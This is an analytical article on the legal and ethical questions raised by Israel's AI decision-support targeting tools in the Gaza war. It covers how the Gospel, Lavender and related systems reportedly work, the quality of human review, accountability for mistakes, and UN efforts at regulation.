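# Legal and ethical analysis of AI decision-support targeting in the Gaza war

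## What are the systems, and what is known about them?

An AI decision-support system is software that processes data and gives people information or recommendations, while a person decides whether to act. In the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas-led attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli military used several such systems to help find buildings and people to attack. Lawyers, ethicists and human rights researchers have disputed whether this use can comply with international humanitarian law, the treaty and customary rules that limit how parties may fight an armed conflict. Because the systems are secret, much of the dispute is factual, over what the software computes and how much people check its output.

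The public debate began in November 2023, when the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published *‘A mass assassination factory’*. The reporters interviewed seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, some of whom described the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a system that recommends buildings to bomb. In April 2024 the two outlets revealed Lavender, which scores people, and Where's Daddy?, a tracking tool. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) drew on six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with such tools. The officers described reviews of about 20 seconds per person.

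The officers are anonymous. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) reported that Abraham sorts sources like these into whistleblowers who believe they took part in crimes and people who see nothing wrong with what they did. The second group makes the reports harder to dismiss, since its members had no obvious wish to discredit the army. The debate continued in late 2026. In September, the German site netzpolitik.org interviewed Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak for *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), about an analysis that finds Lavender in breach of the laws of war. In November, Ben Daniel argued in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

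Human Rights Watch, an international research and advocacy organisation, examined four tools in a September 2024 question-and-answer document. Its researchers relied on public statements by Israeli officials, media reports, interviews with experts and journalists, and data they found that the Israeli military had put online, apparently by mistake. They had no access to the tools and could not document when and where the military used them, or what other intelligence it combined with them. On several points, the document therefore repeats press reports without corroborating them.

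### The four tools

The evacuation monitor is a live map. On 13 October 2023 Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza, and soon afterwards officers showed journalists screens on which Gaza was divided into 620 blocks, each coloured by how many of its residents had left. The system estimates where people are from the cell towers their phones can reach. Press reports say it tracks over one million phones, and Gaza had 1,041,198 active subscriptions before the war. Officers said that the map informed what forces could do in an area and which weapons they would use. The map therefore affects how many civilians a commander expects to find near a target, not the choice of target. Human Rights Watch objects that tower data cannot place a phone precisely. It also says that many phones went dead once Israel cut the power and the network broke down, in which case a block without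 signals may still be full of people.

The military mistakenly posted the data in the source code of its evacuation website, where it was found in May 2024. For each of the 620 blocks, the data included population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census, information on civilian movements, a running count of attacks and the surnames of the largest extended families. Troop positions in the data matched those of mid-November 2023. Human Rights Watch could not definitively confirm the data's origin or use. A soldier later described a related calculation to The Washington Post, which published an investigation in December 2024 based on documents and more than a dozen interviews. Software estimated how many people were in a district from phones near a tower, then divided that number by the number thought to live there. If the result was 25 percent or less, a building showed green, and a commander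 could then decide whether to bomb it. The soldier complained that the formula did not account for switched-off phones or children without phones.

The Gospel identifies structures as targets. The Washington Post described it as machine-learning software built on hundreds of smaller predictive algorithms, which search intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks and return the coordinates of suspected tunnels, rockets and other targets. One algorithm searched satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to conceal digging. A former officer said that the tools compressed a week of work into 30 minutes. Aviv Kochavi, the military's chief of staff until January 2023, said in an interview that +972 Magazine quoted that analysts had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the new system produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021.

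Human Rights Watch, drawing on press reports, attributes four kinds of target to the Gospel: ordinary military targets, tunnels, the family homes of suspected fighters, and "power targets", meaning high-rises and public buildings whose destruction is meant to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. The original +972 Magazine article, however, used the four categories for Israeli air strikes in general and expressly linked the Gospel to one of them, the family homes. The usual distinction, that the Gospel deals with objects and Lavender with people, is less clear for these homes because they become targets based on who lives in them.

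Lavender uses mass surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. According to Abraham's sources, it rates almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Three people familiar with the systems also described such a score to The Washington Post. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, frequently changing address or phone number, or being mentioned in Hamas files could raise a person's score. Some of these features would fit many civilians, because the war displaced most of the population.

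The military uses Where's Daddy? to determine when and where to attack a target. Officers enter people already marked as targets, and the software tracks their phones and alerts an officer when a phone reaches a set location, often the family home. One source told Abraham about adding some 1,200 people to the tracking system, without orders, because the pace of attacks had dropped. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm any other technical details. The organization considers neither cell tower data nor a phone's GPS accurate enough on its own for a precision attack. People in a war zone also swap phones and numbers, so an officer who receives an alert has to assume that the target is carrying the phone.

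### Learning from an incomplete list

Nobody outside the military knows for certain how Lavender computes its score. Human Rights Watch inferred a method from a February 2023 talk by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence division. The officer described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that the military had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this tool was Lavender or one based on the same technology, and identifies the technique as positive-unlabelled learning. It has less evidence about the Gospel, but thinks it probably works the same way.

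An ordinary classifier, such as a spam filter, trains on examples of both kinds, spam and legitimate mail. Positive-unlabelled learning is for cases where the developers have confirmed examples of only one kind. For membership of an armed group it would go roughly as follows:

1. Analysts compile a list of people whom they know or suspect to be members. These are the positives.
2. They add data on the rest of the population. These people carry no label, and the group mixes civilians with members whom the military has not yet found.
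3. The algorithm searches for features, or combinations of features, that are more common on the list than off it, and weights them accordingly.
4. It combines the weights into a score for every person, which ranks the whole population by likeness to the list.
5. Officers choose a cut-off. Everyone above it counts as a suspected member.

A little notation helps to see what the score measures. Let *x* be the data on a person, let *y* = 1 mean that the person is a member, and let *s* = 1 mean that the person is on the list. The algorithm can directly estimate only P(*s* = 1 | *x*), the probability that someone with such data is on the list. The military wants P(*y* = 1 | *x*), the probability that this person is a member. If the list is a random sample of all members, then

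P(*s* = 1 | *x*) = *c* × P(*y* = 1 | *x*),

where *c* is the share of members who are on the list, and ranking people by the first quantity is the same as ranking them by the second. If the list is not a random sample, a high score means only that someone resembles the members whom the military already knew.

Two sources' accounts give reason to doubt that the list was random or accurate. A senior officer told Abraham that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so the known members were probably weighted towards the higher ranks. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If so, some of the "positives" were not fighters, and the algorithm would have learned to flag people like them.

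The cut-off matters as much as the ranking, because fighters are a small minority of the population. Gaza has 2.3 million residents, and +972 Magazine reports an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members. If a hypothetical cut-off caught 90 percent of the members and 1 percent of everyone else, the list would hold 27,000 members and about 22,700 civilians wrongly flagged as lawful targets. Lowering the cut-off would normally lengthen the list and raise the share of civilians on it, and Abraham's sources said that officers did lower it on days when they ran short of targets. They also said that the much-quoted figure of 37,000 marked people was the peak of a number that changed with the definition of a Hamas operative.

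A record of past mistakes would help with all this, and the military seems to have lacked one. In a study of the May 2021 fighting, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, reported that the military had no data to train its algorithms on what is *not* a target, because it had not kept records of the intelligence that analysts examined and then rejected (JINSA, 2021). Just Security's *Unhuman Killings* drew attention to this finding in December 2023. The finding carries some weight because JINSA is not a critic of the technology and credits it with reducing harm to civilians. But it dates from 2021 and concerns target production in general, with rocket launchers and command posts as the examples. Whether the military has kept such records since then is not public. Without them, training lacks the most instructive cases, those that looked suspicious at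 first and turned out to be civilian.

### The military's account

The fullest official description is IDF (2024), *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, which the Israel Defense Forces last updated in October 2026. It describes a chain of human decisions, starting with an intelligence analyst who identifies each target under a standing procedure that binds all intelligence officers. The Gospel may suggest objects for the analyst to look at, but the analyst must independently examine the basis for each suggestion. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. Other professionals add legal, operational and humanitarian considerations, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Every strike requires its own assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm. According to the document, Lavender is a general-purpose database that cross-references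 existing intelligence, and a person's presence in it is never sufficient grounds for attack.

Michael Schmitt, an international lawyer at the US Military Academy at West Point, relays this account and adds detail in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). The Gospel only suggests objects. Analysts query Lavender for the data points on someone they are assessing. At least one higher-level intelligence officer evaluates their conclusion, and a planning cell of operators, planners, intelligence analysts and legal advisers then decides whether and how to attack. Schmitt acknowledges that he has no first-hand knowledge of how the military uses either system. The standing procedure is not public, so he reconstructs parts of it from American practice and his own experience.

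*Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that the two sides agree on what the tools do and differ mainly over framing. This is largely right for the Gospel, and some of the remaining conflict comes from the word "target". In November 2023 the military's spokesperson praised the Gospel for helping to "produce targets at a fast pace", but by June 2024 the military insisted that its tools cannot generate targets on their own. Both statements can be true if the first refers to suggested targets and the second to approved ones.

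Lavender is a harder case. In its April 2024 reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That is hard to reconcile with the February 2023 talk in which, as Abraham reported from footage and slides, a serving commander described rating people by their similarity to known militants and setting a threshold. Calling Lavender a database does not resolve the conflict, since a database can store scores. Schmitt also writes that Lavender has no predictive function, but explains this as not anticipating who might join an armed group in future. The press reports are about estimating who belongs to one now.

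The approval chain is also disputed. Two people told The Washington Post that the military had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction, but cut the requirement to one at the start of the war. A soldier said some poorly trained colleagues attacked people without any corroboration.

### What is confirmed, reported and denied

| Point | Status | Who has confirmed, reported or denied it |
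|---|---|---|
| A phone-based map tracks evacuation across 620 blocks | Confirmed | Officers showed it to journalists |
| The Gospel suggests structures to analysts | Confirmed | IDF |
| Lavender exists and links data on suspected members | Confirmed | IDF, which calls it a database |
| Lavender scores people by likelihood of membership | Reported; denied | Abraham and The Washington Post report it; IDF denies using AI for this |
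| Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning | Reported, as an inference | Human Rights Watch |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people for attack | Reported; denied | Abraham reports it; the military denies that such a kill list exists |
| A tool alerts officers when a target's phone reaches a set place | Function confirmed, details reported | Human Rights Watch; Abraham |
| Officers attacked people on Lavender's output without independent checks | Reported; denied | Abraham and The Washington Post report it; IDF says its rules forbid it |

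The military's and the soldiers' accounts in the last row can both be accurate, because the military answers mostly by describing its rules, while the soldiers describe what they and their colleagues did.

Outside experts cannot see the error rate of any of these tools, how officers reviewed targets in practice, or which strikes relied on the software. In December 2023, Just Security urged policymakers, legislators and the public to demand answers about Israel's tools, including their error rate, the percentage of suggested targets the military approves and how long operators spend checking them. The military's later statements describe the stages of review but give no such figures. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the press claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection.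 Without that inspection, nobody can fully judge the military's assurance that the tools reduce errors either.

### The legal rules at issue

Most of the legal argument concerns three rules. *Distinction* permits attacks only on fighters, military objectives, and civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities. *Precautions in attack* require a force to do what is feasible to verify its targets and to avoid or minimise harm to civilians. *Proportionality* forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates.

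A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. The definition comes from Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Israel is not a party to the protocol but, as Schmitt notes, accepts that this provision reflects customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The Israeli military's published summary of its procedure gives only the first half of the test, the contribution to military action, but Schmitt understands the procedure to apply the article's criteria.

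An attacker must also presume that a person is a civilian if doubt remains about their status. Human Rights Watch argues that a tool like Lavender reverses this presumption, because it rates a whole population for suspicion and so creates presumptions that some of its members are lawful targets.

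## Are these systems autonomous weapons, and does the answer matter?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets from sensor data without further human input. The tools used in Gaza do not meet this definition, a point on which Human Rights Watch and Michael Schmitt agree, although Schmitt views the tools far more favourably. Human Rights Watch describes them as data processing systems that inform military planners, while a person separately decides on each attack and carries it out. Schmitt concludes in his Lieber Institute analysis that people make the critical decisions.

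*Beyond the Headlines* (2024), by the lawyer Tal Mimran and three co-authors, reviews the Israeli military's AI systems on the Lieber Institute's blog, Articles of War. It finds that only Iron Dome and David's Sling, which shoot down incoming rockets and missiles, qualify as autonomous weapons.

Classifying these systems as autonomous weapons changes little about whether a particular attack is lawful, because the attacker must comply with the rules of distinction, precautions and proportionality either way. The classification has more effect on whether a state has to review the software before using it, which treaty talks cover it, and whom a court could convict after a mistake.

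### How thin is the line?

Human Rights Watch argues that the tools present similar problems to autonomous weapons. It says that nobody can properly check or verify the machine-learning output of Lavender and the Gospel, and that both encourage over-reliance because they appear accurate and unbiased. These similar risks do not make the tools autonomous weapons, since an officer can still reject a suggestion. The value of that power depends on whether the officer has meaningful control and resists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine more than its reliability warrants.

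Klaudia Klonowska, a doctoral researcher in international law, writes in *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (Articles of War, 2024) that software governs the behaviour of robotic parts in an autonomous system and how people receive information in a decision-support system. She adds that this distinction blurs in practice because a military can easily network or repurpose software.

Israel's systems already work as a network. In *Targeting Tomorrow*, an article published by the American military communications association AFCEA, Mimran described a chain in which one program, the Alchemist, collects information, a second, the Fire Factory, sorts it, and the Gospel turns it into possible targets. Mimran and colleagues write that the Fire Factory also calculates ammunition, proposes timelines and allocates targets. According to The Ploughshares Monitor's *AI targeting in Gaza and beyond* (2024), another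 application passed the tools' recommendations to air and ground forces in 2021. Software is therefore involved in most steps between collecting data and striking. If a military connected such a chain to a weapon and removed the human approvals, it would have something close to an autonomous weapon without rewriting the targeting algorithm. But even the most critical press reports from Gaza describe a person approving each target, however briefly.

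The best-documented example of repurposing is the US military's Project Maven. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) recounts how it began as a tool for analysing video and how operators who experimented with it turned it into a targeting tool. US forces used its successor to help identify targets in Iran in early 2026. Maven is still decision support, but its users moved it much closer to the use of force than it was originally meant to be.

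### Would the Gospel need a legal review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Mimran and colleagues argue that the Gospel should be reviewed under this article as a "means of warfare". The Gospel cannot itself cause injury or damage, so they do not consider it a weapon. Means of warfare is a broader category that includes military equipment, systems and platforms that facilitate operations, such as a surveillance system that can collect information about potential targets. The paper places the Gospel in this category because it processes such information to help commanders choose what to attack.

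On this reading, calling Lavender a database would not exempt it, since a database of suspected fighters also facilitates attacks. Taken literally, the definition might even cover an army's radios and lorries. The surveillance example suggests it would be more sensible to limit the definition to equipment that affects whom or what a force attacks.

There is a good argument that Israel should review these tools, but it is less clear that the law requires it to, because Israel has not joined the protocol. Mimran and colleagues doubt that Article 36 has become customary law. Assaad and Dorsey think it arguably has, in which case it would bind Israel anyway. The UN Human Rights Committee has also read the right to life as calling for such reviews, but its reading is not binding.

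A review could also miss the main problem. Assaad, an engineer, and Dorsey, a lawyer, think Lavender and the Gospel could in principle pass a formal Article 36 review, because the problem lies mostly in how a military uses them. Software that suggests buildings for an analyst to examine is not unlawful in itself, so reviewers who looked only at the software would find little to object to.

Testing is hard too. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) explains that engineers struggle to apply formal verification methods to probabilistic systems. They rely on simulations and operational trials, which give only a partial picture of how a system performs and fails. Data from one conflict may also be a poor guide to another. Assaad and Dorsey add that models can change after deployment and that users find new functions for them, so one review before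 first use is not enough. For a tool like Lavender, a useful review would have to establish at least:

- what share of the people it flags are civilians, measured on wartime data, because displacement changes the phone and address patterns that reportedly feed the score;
- how that share grows as officers lower the cut-off, since a test at one cut-off does not show that a lower one is acceptable;
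- whether an analyst can trace a suggestion back to the underlying intelligence in the time available;
- which changes to the data, the model or its use require a new review.

### Two UN tracks and a proposed moratorium

Talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The talks do not cover decision-support systems, because states do not regard these as weapons. The Ploughshares Monitor suggested in 2024 that classifying such systems as a "means of warfare" could in theory bring them into the talks. It also warned that a single state, such as Russia, can block progress because the convention works by consensus.

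That warning has held up. In November 2025, 156 states backed a resolution in a General Assembly committee that called on the Geneva talks to complete the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). A year later the talks ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 participating countries will keep talking until 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the watered-down outcome to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States. The outcome left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. A treaty confined to autonomous weapons would in any case not cover the Gospel or Lavender.

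The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate General Assembly process on military AI more broadly. Its first resolution, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. The secretary-general published a report on the subject in June 2025. Resolution 80/58 followed on 1 December 2025 and provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. The United Nations recorded 167 votes in favour and five against, from Israel, the United States, Russia, North Korea and Burundi. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024. It objected that this one risked leading towards global governance of military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

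The exchanges took place on 15–17 June 2026, and the United States did not attend. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that the proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Participants reached no consensus on any proposal, and Russia firmly opposed binding measures. Most agreed that more consultations would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador asked states to consider follow-up steps for the General Assembly's autumn session. The resolution called only for a factual summary of the discussion for that session. By December 2026, neither track had produced a binding rule on decision-support systems.

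Human Rights Watch wrote its 2026 briefing for the June meeting. Together with the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, it called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions", and for states to disclose what part AI plays in their use of force. The moratorium would last until states had put several safeguards in place:

- Targeting systems would not use unreliable data or data that someone had gathered in breach of human rights.
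- People would keep meaningful control, with speed and scale inside the limits of what users can mentally handle.
- No life-and-death decision would become automatic in practice.
- Every system would be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

Autonomous weapons are outside the proposal, because Human Rights Watch wants a separate treaty for them.

A moratorium would do little unless its wording made clear what "basis" means. Israel could accept it and claim that it already complies, since the military's stated rules forbid attacks based on the software's output alone. If "basis" includes the suggestion that first draws an analyst's attention to a building, the moratorium would rule out the Gospel's main function. That broader reading conflicts with Schmitt's argument that failing to use such systems could itself sometimes breach the duty to take feasible precautions, because they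 show analysts relevant intelligence they might otherwise miss. The political obstacle is that Israel and the United States, which both use such tools, voted against even holding the talks.

### Who answers for a mistake?

Autonomous weapons raise the worry that no person decided to attack, whereas with decision support a person did decide but may have a defence. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) explains that war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. An officer who bombs a civilian because software misidentified him meant to hit a fighter, so the legal question becomes whether relying on the software was a reasonable mistake. Schmitt points out that the state remains responsible even when soldiers exceed their authority, but state responsibility does not make any individual criminally liable.

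Scharf and Bazzy therefore turn to command responsibility. Under this doctrine, a commander is criminally liable for crimes by subordinates under the commander's effective control if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is easier to meet than intent, and it comes with a duty to seek out reasonably available information. Scharf and Bazzy want courts to treat targeting software as a "digital subordinate". A commander would have to make sure it had been rigorously tested, monitor it and be able to stop it. The duty to discipline would apply to the people behind the software.

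Scharf and Bazzy's proposal to treat software as a commander's subordinate has practical appeal, because a commander who never asked for Lavender's error rate could not easily plead ignorance. Its legal basis is weaker, because command responsibility depends on a crime by a subordinate, and software cannot form the intent that most war crimes require. If the officer who approved the strike made an honest and reasonable mistake, there may be no underlying crime. Scharf and Bazzy present their proposal as a flexible application of existing principles, but a court would have to relax one of the doctrine's basic conditions. Where officers knowingly attacked civilians or covered up such attacks, the ordinary doctrine already applies to their commanders.

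Statistical errors make proof harder still. Suppose a commander approves a list of 1,000 people, knowing that about one in ten is a civilian but not which ones. Any single person on the list is probably a lawful target. A prosecutor who charges one strike has evidence about the list but very little about the person targeted. It would make more sense to charge the decision to attack people on the list without further checks, because the commander knew the error rate when making that decision.

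The prosecutor would also have to reconstruct what the software did. Scharf and Bazzy note that a model may have changed since the strike, that even its designers may be unable to explain an output, and that several systems and people may have contributed to the harm. The same problem affects their own article, which attributes roughly 25,000 deaths in Gaza to strikes on targets that AI systems identified. Outsiders cannot verify that figure without knowing which strikes relied on the software.

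Some cases involve no software error. Scharf and Bazzy describe a strike in late 2023 on Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. The military had estimated his location with an AI tool that analysed intercepted calls. The strike killed him and more than 125 civilians, and people inside the military had warned that it would destroy several apartment buildings. Because the tool helped find the right man, a court would mainly have to ask what harm the commanders expected to civilians, which does not require a new theory of AI liability.

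Scharf and Bazzy would extend responsibility to developers and procurement officers, whom they call de facto commanders. That stretches the doctrine further, since a programmer can alter a model but usually has no power to stop or punish the officer who uses it. Their second route, accessory liability, suits developers better. In 2014 the International Criminal Court convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, as an accessory for knowingly contributing to a group's crimes, partly by supplying weapons. But that group meant to commit crimes, so the comparison does not extend to engineers who build an inaccurate tool for a force that intends lawful attacks. Scharf and Bazzy reject the simplest alternative, strict liability, which would allow convictions without proof of fault. They argue that it would require new treaty law and cite fears that reopening the Geneva Conventions could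 weaken them.

Klonowska argues that the debate has largely overlooked the engineers. Calling the software a "black box" obscures the fact that engineers choose the model, the training data and the labels, and may keep relabelling data while the system is in use. Someone decides who counts as a "Hamas operative" in the training data. If Lavender's training examples of operatives did include civil defence workers, that choice affected who came under suspicion before any analyst saw a name.

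Engineers also help decide how much error is acceptable. Klonowska gives the example of a system that reaches 90 percent accuracy in testing. That figure could mean that 90 percent of the people the system flags are fighters and one in ten is a civilian. It could also mean that the system correctly classifies 90 percent of fighters and 90 percent of civilians. In a population like Gaza's, with 30,000 fighters among 2.3 million residents, such a system would flag 27,000 fighters and 227,000 civilians, so almost nine in ten flagged people would be civilians. A commander told only "90 percent" would not know which meaning applied. Klonowska adds that institutions often do not expect engineers to document such choices carefully, so an investigator may find no record of who accepted the figure or what they took it to mean.

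## Does a person who approves a suggested target really decide?

The Israeli military's rules require a person to approve every target that software suggests. According to Abraham's sources, this approval could be cursory early in the war. The army let officers adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to check thoroughly why the software had marked someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

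### The 20-second review

Opinio Juris' *Lavender Unveiled* (2024) quotes an officer who reviewed dozens of people a day and said they had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Officers assumed that Lavender was wrong if it had marked a woman and right if it had marked a man, though they knew it made other mistakes. Ynetnews reported that the intelligence unit had checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and put its accuracy at 90 percent.

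If nine in ten people on a list are members of an armed group, checking a person's sex does little to identify those who are not. The odds that any one person on the list is a member are 9 to 1. New evidence multiplies those odds by the ratio of how often it turns up for members to how often it turns up for civilians on the list. If nearly everyone on the list is a man, the ratio for being male is close to 1 and the odds barely change. An intercepted call that is four times as likely for a member as for a civilian would raise the odds to 36 to 1, a probability of about 97 percent. This works only if the call is independent evidence. If it already went into the Lavender score, the officer is counting it twice.

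The military denies that its officers work like this. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes the military's reply that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of the targets. But Klonowska noted in June 2024 that the military had not disclosed how long a review takes.

In his Lieber Institute analysis, Schmitt replies that the 20-second review is one step in a longer process, so a fair assessment would also have to cover how Lavender produces its output and what happens after the review. That is reasonable, but the later steps can catch a misidentified target only if somebody checks again whether he is a fighter. The officer with the 20-second routine said that a check of expected civilian harm still followed, but such a check counts the people around the target and would not reveal that the target himself was a civilian. Schmitt also says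 that an analyst can verify a rocket launcher very quickly but needs far more effort to verify a suspected fighter who is not fighting at the time. A man whom the military tracks to his family home would require that greater effort.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) go further than Schmitt. In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, they conclude that the early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were likely incorrect, and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. They cite a December 2024 investigation by The Washington Post. The corroboration rule that its sources described conflicts with the claim that officers needed no other evidence, but a soldier told the newspaper that some colleagues ignored the rule. If commanders had decided that 90 percent was good enough, one would also expect very short reviews. The 20-second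 review was probably not standard for every target, but it is a credible description of what some officers did early in the war.

### What meaningful human control would require

Critics of these reviews often appeal to meaningful human control, the standard that people must have enough understanding, time and authority to decide for themselves whether to use force. Article 36, a British advocacy group, introduced the phrase in 2013 in the debate on autonomous weapons, and writers now also apply it to decision support. In Klonowska's survey of expert responses to Gaza, one commentator argues that short deliberation undermines such control, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 warns that people may become "cogs in a mechanized process".

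The time an officer needs depends on the target, so a fixed minimum would make little sense. The lawyers Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey argue that an attacker cannot take the required precautions without time to "delve deep into the target". They would apply this to any rushed attack, whether or not software suggested it.

To understand a suggested target, a person needs access to the underlying intelligence. Schmitt believes that analysts can open the raw material behind a suggestion from the Gospel. RUSI's commentary goes further, arguing that the analyst and the commander should both understand how and why a model produced a target and with what level of certainty, and that other intelligence should normally corroborate the result. Corroboration is the more practical requirement, since even a specialist may struggle to explain one score from a complex model. But corroboration becomes difficult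 if people further up the chain of command do not know where the intelligence came from. The Washington Post found that reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether human analysts or software had produced the intelligence, so a commander could not have used those reports to identify software output and treat it more cautiously.

The officer also needs the authority to refuse. Mimran and his co-authors point out that an Israeli commander can always disregard a recommendation, although Mimran has said elsewhere that people are more likely to accept one under pressure. How often officers reject suggestions is one sign of whether they use this authority. If Lavender is wrong about one person in ten, a review that worked well would reject roughly one in ten of the people it marks. A rejection rate close to zero would mean the review catches almost none of these errors. The military could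 publish the rejection rate without revealing how the software works.

### Is a person in the loop enough?

In December 2023, before the Lavender reports, Brianna Rosen argued in Just Security that AI was already contributing to mass civilian harm with people fully "in the loop". In earlier wars, Israel ran out of known targets. Software removed that limit and made it practical to attack junior operatives who had not been worth the effort before. Israel struck roughly 25,000 targets in just over two months, more than four times as many as in previous wars in Gaza. Rosen concludes that the people reviewing targets probably could not keep up, and that automation bias made them less likely to challenge what they saw. She wants militaries to use the time software saves for pauses and closer review.

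The pace alone does not prove that reviews were superficial. The military said it had completed more than 12,000 targets in the first 27 days, or about 440 a day. If each review took one person an hour, 55 people working eight-hour shifts could review that many. Rosen's argument depends on how many qualified reviewers the military had, a number it has not disclosed. The Conversation cites an Israeli intelligence official who said that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", which is some evidence that the military had too few reviewers. Rosen acknowledges other possible causes of the death toll, including looser targeting rules, unguided bombs and Hamas's practice of hiding among civilians.

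Schmitt expects less deference to software. He writes that people with military experience often trust their own instincts more than a machine's conclusions, and that commanders in particular are confident in their abilities and do not want to lose control of decisions. He sees this as a risk too, because an analyst may dismiss accurate information that would have protected civilians. Rosen and Schmitt both rely here on general knowledge of how people behave in war, and neither had data on how soldiers respond to targeting software.

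### What the experiments found

Schmitt describes what researchers call algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is correct or reliable. It can be as deadly as automation bias. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

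The most relevant experiments are in *Black Box Warfare*, by Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky (2026), who replicated the interface and functions of a real military decision-support system and tested the replica on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants assessed proposed strikes using intelligence from either the software or human analysts. They were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from the software, especially when expected collateral damage was high. Explanations of the software's recommendations reduced this aversion. Shereshevsky, one of the three researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that more detailed information eliminated the gap and that the team found no evidence of automation bias.

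This seriously challenges the assumption that soldiers simply defer to software, because the participants came from the military in question. But a gap in approval rates shows which source people trust more, not whether they can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. If participants approved 90 percent of strikes based on human intelligence and 80 percent of those based on software, they would be showing algorithm aversion while still approving most of the software's suggestions. And if explanations make people more willing to approve those suggestions, civilians benefit only when the suggestions are right.

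Kahn and colleagues did measure right and wrong answers. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, and they compared the results with those of 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education. The experiment went as follows:

1. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail.
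2. They classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the image hidden.
3. After most answers they received advice from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and varied at random whether the advice was correct.
4. Participants then kept their answer or changed it.

The main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

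| Response to AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a modelled share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public did, but the reason is less clear. The cadets had more technical education, did better in the practice rounds (77 percent correct against 52 percent), and took the test three years later. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but the researchers do not claim to have proved that West Point's training caused the difference.

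The last row probably overstates algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each did five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of the test involved AI advice, so cadets would have received it in about 524 of those trials. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to include trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who was right, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice. The researchers also caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the AI.

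The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is accurate. Israeli officers who heard that Lavender was 90 percent accurate had a similar reason to trust it, although a figure from one sample may not hold once commanders lower the cut-off or the war changes how civilians behave.

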